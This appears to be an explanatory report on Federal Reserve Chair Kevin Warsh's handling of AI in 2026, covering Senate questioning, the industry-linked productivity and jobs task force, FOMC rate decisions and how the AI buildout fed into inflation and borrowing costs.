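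That is probably right, but the consequences could be serious because spending is so large. If AI spending is 8 percent of output and falls by a quarter, that is a drop of 2 percent of output. If half of that money would have bought imported equipment, demand for American goods and services falls by about 1 percent. By the usual rule of thumb, roughly 850,000 more people would be out of work, and Taylor's rule would lower the policy rate by half a point. People who lost money on AI shares would probably spend less too.

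Warsh's guess in April that AI would add a few tenths of a percent to demand also looks low given Bloomberg's figure. If AI spending is already 8 percent of output, growth of 5 percent in a year would add 0.4 percent to demand, and most AI companies were growing much faster than that. Imports would reduce the effect, as would cuts in other investment to make room for AI.

Warnock was slightly out of date about profits, though he couldn't have known it. Anthropic had just had a quarter with an operating profit, before it returned to a loss. The capital markets also hadn't dried up by November, when the company went public.

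Warnock then asked what would happen to Americans' retirement savings if AI turned out to be a bubble and popped. Someone with $200,000 saved for retirement might have $60,000 of it in AI and chip companies through ordinary stock funds. If those shares lose half their value, she loses $30,000. At 35 she can wait for a recovery, but at 64 she may have to delay retiring.

Warsh said he wasn't in the business of writing "a Wall Street newsletter". He agreed that booms and busts harm the economy and make the Fed's job harder. He also saw signs of "a broadening out", because earnings had been rising at a wider range of companies for several quarters. That helps savers somewhat, but ordinary index funds invest most heavily in the most valuable companies, so their owners would still have had a lot of money in the technology giants. Warsh didn't say how large the losses might be or what the Fed would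 do about them.

### The task force on productivity and jobs

Much of the argument about AI that day was over whom Warsh had picked to study it. On June 17 he had announced five task forces to review how the Fed conducts monetary policy. Four cover its communications, balance sheet, economic data and approach to inflation. The fifth, on productivity and jobs, is meant to assess the economic effects of AI and other new general-purpose technologies "to inform the Federal Reserve's policy judgments". Outside advisers lead the groups with help from Fed staff and report to the FOMC. Warsh told senators he had given the groups six months for work that people had said would take years.

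The Fed named three leaders for the productivity and jobs group on July 9. FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) describes their jobs, and all three have ties to the industry:

| Member | Position | Tie to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Has made billions from AI, according to Senator Tina Smith |
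| Asha Sharma | Executive vice president at Microsoft and chief executive of its Xbox games business | Works for a company that develops and sells AI |
| Charles I. Jones | Economics professor at Stanford | On leave to do research at Anthropic |

Smith asked whether anyone on the task force had labor market experience or could speak as an employer rather than an investor. She noted that Andreessen was a major donor to Trump and that Sharma had recently overseen thousands of layoffs at Xbox. She said people likely to get richer from AI might not seem credible to workers who feared for their jobs.

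Warsh called it "a fair question" and said the three were among the smartest people he knew. He singled out Jones, whose research he described as "very focused" on what technology shocks do to labor markets. He expected the task force to hear from workers and employers whom AI would affect. He said the Fed hadn't "outsourced this decision to three people", only some of the thinking. He and 18 colleagues, including the seven regional bank presidents without a vote that year, would decide what to make of the findings. Warsh added that he didn't think the three had a credibility deficit, even if Smith did.

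Warsh was right that the task force has no power over interest rates. But its leaders can influence the decision by choosing which studies to take seriously and which businesses to hear from, especially when the official statistics are so inconclusive. Greenspan's success in 1996 showed that a persuasive interpretation of thin evidence can win over a committee.

We also can't tell from their ties to AI which way they would lean on jobs. Someone with a stake in an AI company has a reason to expect large productivity gains, but large gains may come with large job losses, and Anthropic's chief executive has given some of the starkest warnings about entry-level work. An investor might play down those losses to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them to show how powerful the technology is. The more likely problem is that all three would assume AI will transform the economy. A labor representative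 would add a missing perspective, but so would an economist who expects small gains.

Warnock raised the same objection and asked for a yes or no on whether the Fed would add anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh did not promise to add anyone. He answered that one of the three members was an academic who had studied how earlier technologies displaced labor, and that the three were "not the deciders".

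Blunt Rochester also returned to AI. She asked that "Main Street has equal footing to Wall Street" and hoped the Fed would hear from families and businesses as well as from economists and technology executives. Warsh gave his "commitment" to keep the Fed's focus on Main Street. Kennedy doesn't appear to have raised AI again, although Warnock's question about profits was similar to Kennedy's warning in April.

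### The August letter

At a July 29 press conference, a reporter asked Warsh about the possible conflicts of interest. He replied that he had looked for "the best subject matter experts anywhere in the world" and wanted people who might disagree, so that each task force could have its own "family fight".

Six Democrats on the Banking Committee replied in a letter of August 12 (Office of Senator Raphael Warnock, 2026). Warnock, Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Blunt Rochester and Andy Kim signed it. They wrote that a group whose members all had financial ties to the AI industry could not produce the disagreement Warsh said he wanted. They also objected that he had described Jones as an academic without mentioning that he was on leave at Anthropic.

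Their main request was that, before the task force began issuing recommendations, Warsh add people who represented workers and had no financial ties to the AI industry. They didn't ask him to remove anyone, and they said they were glad the Fed was studying the subject. Their argument was partly about fairness and partly about evidence, since workers see firsthand how AI is changing their daily tasks.

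The argument about evidence is a good one. Payroll records can show that a firm has hired fewer junior accountants, but not whether AI now does the work or the remaining staff are working longer hours. The people in the office would know, but they would be less help in judging how much AI will raise national productivity. METR's first experiment with programmers showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

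Warsh doesn't appear to have published a reply. The task force went ahead and held a conference in November.

### How the questions changed between April and July

Four Democrats at the July hearing had also questioned Warsh in April, and their subjects had shifted.

| Senator | April 21 | July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Hollen | Whether AI could justify a rate of 1 percent or less by the end of the year | Whether Warsh had spoken with Trump since taking office |
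| Blunt Rochester | What happens if the productivity gains don't arrive in time | Whether the Fed would listen to families and businesses affected by AI |
| Smith | Weak job growth | Who on the task force could speak for workers or employers |
| Warnock | Weak job growth, as his time ran out | An AI bubble, retirement savings and the task force |

In April the senators were mostly judging Warsh's forecast of productivity gains from AI. By July they were asking more about the damage AI might do and whether he was listening to the right people. Some of this change came from his new job, because a chair has advisers to appoint and phone calls to disclose. Warsh had also become more cautious about the productivity gains, so the senators had less of a forecast to dispute.

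Blunt Rochester was already concerned about workers in April. After that month's hearing, her office said she had pressed Warsh on "his willingness to gamble with America’s workforce" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Pushes Fed Chair Nominee Kevin Warsh on Independence*, 2026). Her spoken questions that day were mostly about productivity and interest rates, but in July she asked about workers directly.

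Warsh had never answered Blunt Rochester's written question about which indicators would show that he was wrong about AI. The question had become more urgent by July, because he was now in charge of the Fed and prices were rising faster. But the senators who pressed him on AI at the July hearing spent much of their time on the three people advising him instead.

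## Interest rates and inflation under Warsh

When Warsh took office in May, people in financial markets still expected lower interest rates. The Federal Reserve's April minutes describe a survey in which the median forecast was two quarter-point cuts by early 2027. The Fed hasn't cut since. It raised the policy rate in September, with Warsh voting for the increase, and by early December investors expected another.

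### The FOMC's decisions from June to October

The FOMC met four times between June and October.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Hold at 3.5 to 3.75% | 12–0 | Inflation is elevated, partly because of supply shocks in energy and other sectors |
| July 29 | Hold at 3.5 to 3.75% | 9–3 | The same as in June |
| September 16 | Raise to 3.75 to 4% | 12–0 | An increase will bring inflation back to 2 percent sooner |
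| October 28 | Hold at 3.75 to 4% | 10–2 | More information will help the FOMC decide what to do |

All five dissenting votes were for a quarter-point increase. Nobody voted for a cut.

In its statement after Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the Federal Reserve described productivity growth and capital investment as "strong". The FOMC has repeated that view of productivity in every statement since, including the one announcing a rate increase. It evidently didn't think strong productivity growth was enough to bring inflation down.

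In June, Fed officials also discussed AI as a possible reason to raise rates. Most described scenarios in which inflation stayed high because of AI-related demand, the conflict in the Middle East or tariffs, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). Almost all of them thought the Fed would then probably need to raise rates. In other scenarios, inflation soon started to fall, and officials could leave rates alone or eventually lower them.

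In July, three regional bank presidents, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted to raise interest rates immediately. A month later, Warsh said "a good majority" had preferred to wait for news about supply chains, investment and geopolitics.

By September the job market had improved, which weakened what had been the best argument in April for a rate cut. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July and August, and hiring picked up in August. Warsh told reporters that inflation was "too high and has been for too long", according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Fed officials' median forecast put PCE inflation at 3.7 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027. Roytburg's *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (2026) reported that their median forecast for interest rates included no cuts through 2027.

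Warsh described the September increase as removing "a dose of accommodation". EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026) noted that the Fed had previously called its policy "modestly restrictive". The change matters for the dispute over the neutral rate because, if policy was accommodative at 3.6 percent, the neutral rate was higher than that and the Fed had been stimulating the economy while inflation was well above target. Warsh didn't say that AI had raised the neutral rate, but he no longer treated the existing rate as a restraint that the Fed could safely loosen.

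The September increase also only roughly kept up with inflation, so borrowing was about as expensive in real terms as when senators questioned Warsh in April. The policy rate minus inflation was about 0.6 percent in April. After the increase, the policy rate was about 3.9 percent and core inflation was 3.4 percent, for a real rate of about 0.5 percent.

### Why the Fed paused in October

The October meeting ended six days before the midterm elections. Hammack dissented again, this time with Governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump was trying to fire. Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reported that both wanted another quarter point. A governor and a regional bank president hadn't dissented together since 1992, according to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026).

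In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) explained the pause by saying that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, though he was still "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight. He said that business investment was probably growing at about a double-digit pace, led by high-tech spending, and that energy prices were rising again. Most of that sounds like a case for another increase. Asked whether rates might already be at the right level, he said that the "monetary medicine" was "starting to work some", but that there were no firm conclusions.

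Levin wrote that a Bloomberg index of 50 AI-related companies fell by as much as 10 percent in October and that borrowing costs rose sharply for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends on debt to expand. Investors worried that revenue growth might slow and that data center companies might struggle to keep financing their expansion. Levin thought the pause in interest rate increases was sensible but feared that Warsh, having staked so much on AI, would overreact to trouble in the industry and give up on further increases.

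Warsh thought the September rate increase had already made investors choosier about technology. This suggests that interest rates affect AI investment, at least for companies that borrow heavily, but the evidence is weak because doubts about revenue would have hurt those companies even if the Fed had not raised rates.

### Inflation since the hearing

Inflation rose on every main measure after February, the last month of data from before the oil shock.

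| Change over 12 months | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 2.4% | 3.8% in April, 3.7% in September |
| PCE index | 2.8% | 3.7% in July, 3.8% in August |
| Core PCE index | 3.0% | 3.4% in July and August |

The August figures are Fed staff estimates. September's increase in the consumer price index was the largest in four months, mostly because of gasoline, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that inflation accelerated again in October.

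At the end of September, the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed how it calculates PCE inflation. Fed staff estimated that the new method would lower August inflation to 3.6 percent and core inflation to 3.2 percent. Comparing those figures with February's would be misleading, because February's use the old method.

According to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, staff attributed the rise in inflation over the past year mostly to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical conflict, and higher prices for technology goods because of the AI buildout. The minutes don't include estimates of how much each contributed, but the old method can still provide a partial breakdown.

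In August, PCE inflation was 1.8 percentage points above the 2 percent target. Core inflation was already 1 point above the target in February, before the war affected prices, and it rose another 0.4 points by August. The remaining 0.4 points came from food and energy prices rising faster than other prices.

Energy directly accounts for less than a quarter of the excess. Its total effect is larger because airlines, delivery companies and fertilizer makers pass on their fuel costs, which raises other prices. The remaining 1.4 points include the effects of tariffs and AI, along with ordinary inflation in rents and services. A tariff increase raises prices once, so its effect should fade from the annual figure unless Trump raises tariffs again.

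The three causes can't easily account for how widespread inflation was. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said that 54 percent of the prices in the PCE index had risen by more than 3 percent in the past year. The share had been 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic and about 77 percent at its peak afterward. An oil shock and a chip shortage would mostly affect the prices of things that use a lot of fuel or electronics. When more than half of prices are rising quickly, the Fed also has to consider that overall demand may be too strong, or that firms may have become used to raising prices.

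Wage growth doesn't seem to have caused the rise in inflation. Hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent over the year to August, more slowly than a year earlier. Warsh's AI argument depends on wages rising slowly while productivity grows, and in 2026 they did, but inflation rose anyway. Warsh weakened his own argument at Jackson Hole when he said that wage growth had not been a reliable guide to future inflation for a very long time.

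### How AI made computers more expensive

Computers are the clearest example of AI raising prices for households. AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of chip, leaves manufacturers with less silicon for the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. Computer makers then compete for a smaller supply of ordinary memory, which raises its price.

Prices of personal computers and peripheral equipment rose 9.7 percent in a year, according to Levin, which would add $97 to the price of a $1,000 laptop. If the laptop's memory used to cost the manufacturer $80, and the manufacturer passed on only the extra cost, the price of memory would have had to more than double. Tariffs and a weaker dollar may explain some of the increase, since most computers are imported and both make imports more expensive.

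The effect on overall inflation is small. If households spend half a percent of their budgets on computers and accessories, a 9.7 percent increase in their prices adds about 0.05 percentage points to inflation. If computer prices would otherwise have fallen by 5 percent, as they often did in the past, AI's contribution is about 0.07 points. If phones, game consoles and other electronics went up just as much, and all of these together made up 3 percent of spending, the contribution would be about 0.3 points, or about a fifth of the amount by which core inflation exceeded the target.

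Officials who blame AI for inflation must therefore be thinking of more than memory chips. Data centers also need electricians, construction crews and power, and rising technology stocks encourage shareholders to spend. Those effects could be much larger, but they are harder to trace because other things also raise electricity bills and wages.

AI may have raised the cost of borrowing too. Treasury yields rose by about 0.35 points between the July and September meetings. According to the September minutes, market commentators attributed part of the rise to the debt AI companies were issuing to build data centers. If that's right, families taking out mortgages were competing with AI companies for the same savings. Economists had predicted that an AI boom would push interest rates up, but the prospect of a Fed rate increase and the strong economy also raised yields over the summer.

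### What Warsh said about AI as chair

At Jackson Hole on August 28, Warsh called AI "potentially a new factor of production" and said the chance of substantially higher growth was rising. He cited reports that the two leading labs were selling access to their models at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times the rate a year earlier. But he presented AI's effect on productivity as an open question. He barely mentioned AI in his assessment of inflation, except to attribute more than half of the year's growth in business investment to it.

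Warsh's view of inflation had changed since April, when he told Cortez Masto that the trend was "quite favorable". He said some of the summer's figures had been better than expected, but that they "do not tell me that underlying trends have meaningfully improved". He took responsibility on the Fed's behalf for 65 months of high inflation and said the central bank's main focus should be on prices.

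The economist Robin Brooks explains the tougher speech differently. *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that long-term Treasury yields had risen so much after the July meeting that Warsh had to sound tough on inflation. If Brooks is right, the speech shows what bond investors would tolerate and is little evidence of whether Warsh had changed his mind about AI.

Warsh came closest to his critics' view on October 16, at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. He said central bankers had to recognize AI as "a shock", and that it was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side". In April, Blunt Rochester had worried about this kind of delay. Warsh still expected AI to create productivity and wealth eventually, but he said the path there was "likely to be a very bumpy one".

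A month later, on November 16, he opened a conference in San Francisco for the task force on productivity and jobs. He described three scenarios for what the Fed now calls "super intelligence", or SI. They were illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026):

- AI raises productivity, and workers and owners share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average, and the country stays close to full employment.
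- Growth is just as strong, but AI replaces many workers and they struggle to find other jobs. Unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment.
- The returns on AI investment disappoint and share prices fall. The economy slows and unemployment rises.

Fed staff had begun to study AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). This approach was more careful than Warsh's 2025 article, in which he predicted only that AI would lower inflation. It also partly answers Warnock, who had asked in July what would happen if the boom failed.

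The second scenario concerns jobs, which Moreno had asked about. In April, Warsh did not predict a shock to employment, but now he described one. He said unemployment would rise above the level consistent with full employment, implying that the economy would have spare capacity, which would be a reason to cut rates. Cook had warned in February that this might be wrong, because workers whose skills are obsolete may not be able to fill the jobs that a rate cut creates.

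Warsh never mentioned inflation in the speech, Rugaber noted, although many of his colleagues were blaming data centers for rising prices. His three scenarios did not include the one the Fed seemed to be in, where companies spend heavily on AI and prices rise, but the productivity gains have yet to arrive. Avoiding hints about the December decision could have been a reason to leave this out, but he had discussed the same problem in Bangkok a month earlier without revealing what he would do in October.

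Between April and November, Warsh continued to expect large gains from AI and to refuse to give forward guidance. He still offered no date by which the gains should appear and no figure that would show he was wrong. His idea of shrinking the Fed's balance sheet as a way to lower rates also remained untested. At all four meetings, the FOMC kept its policy of maintaining ample reserves (the deposits that banks hold at the Fed), and this policy limits how far the Fed can shrink its bond holdings.

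### The December meeting and Van Hollen's deadline

As of December 6, the FOMC had not yet held its last meeting of the year and was due to announce its decision on December 9. According to Levin, investors put the odds of a December increase at around 95 percent before the October meeting and about 83 percent after it. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reported that the October minutes showed broad support for further increases, and that Christopher Waller backed a possible quarter-point increase in December without ruling out more. By December 4, markets were treating a quarter-point increase as all but certain, according to Once's *Fed rate hike all but certain* (2026).

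Trump said that Warsh had called him that week to tell him the economy was in great shape. Brooks took this as a sign that Warsh was preparing for a rate increase. Van Hollen had spent the summer asking Warsh to disclose conversations of this kind.

An increase would bring the policy rate to between 4 and 4.25 percent. The FOMC would instead have to cut by nearly three points at a single meeting, with inflation almost twice its target, to reach the 1 percent that Van Hollen asked about in April. Assuming, as before, a neutral rate of 1 percent and no output gap, core inflation of 3.4 percent raises the rate given by Taylor's rule to 5.1 percent, from 4.5 percent in April. Van Hollen was right that AI would not make a rate of 1 percent possible by the end of 2026.

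The case for 1 percent would have been weak even without the oil shock. Without the war, core inflation might have stayed near February's 3.0 percent, and the rule would still have given 4.5 percent. But the war makes it harder to judge Warsh's more modest claim that AI would leave some room for lower rates. If oil prices had stayed steady, the Fed might have made the two small cuts that people expected in the spring, and Warsh might have credited AI for them.

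Nobody can observe what interest rates would have been without AI. If AI took 0.3 points off inflation by making office work cheaper and added 0.3 points by raising the prices of chips, electricity and construction, overall inflation would be the same as without AI. The Fed's decisions reflect only the combined effect of everything that moves prices, so they can't show that AI has no disinflationary effect.

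Seven months of rate decisions also don't settle whether AI will lower inflation over several years, as Warsh predicted in 2025. Even a sharp fall in inflation in 2027 wouldn't prove him right, because officials already expect one, and the effects of tariffs and oil should fade from the annual figures. His prediction would have better support if prices rose noticeably more slowly in services where firms use AI heavily, such as accounting or software, than in those where they use it little, such as haircuts or home repairs.
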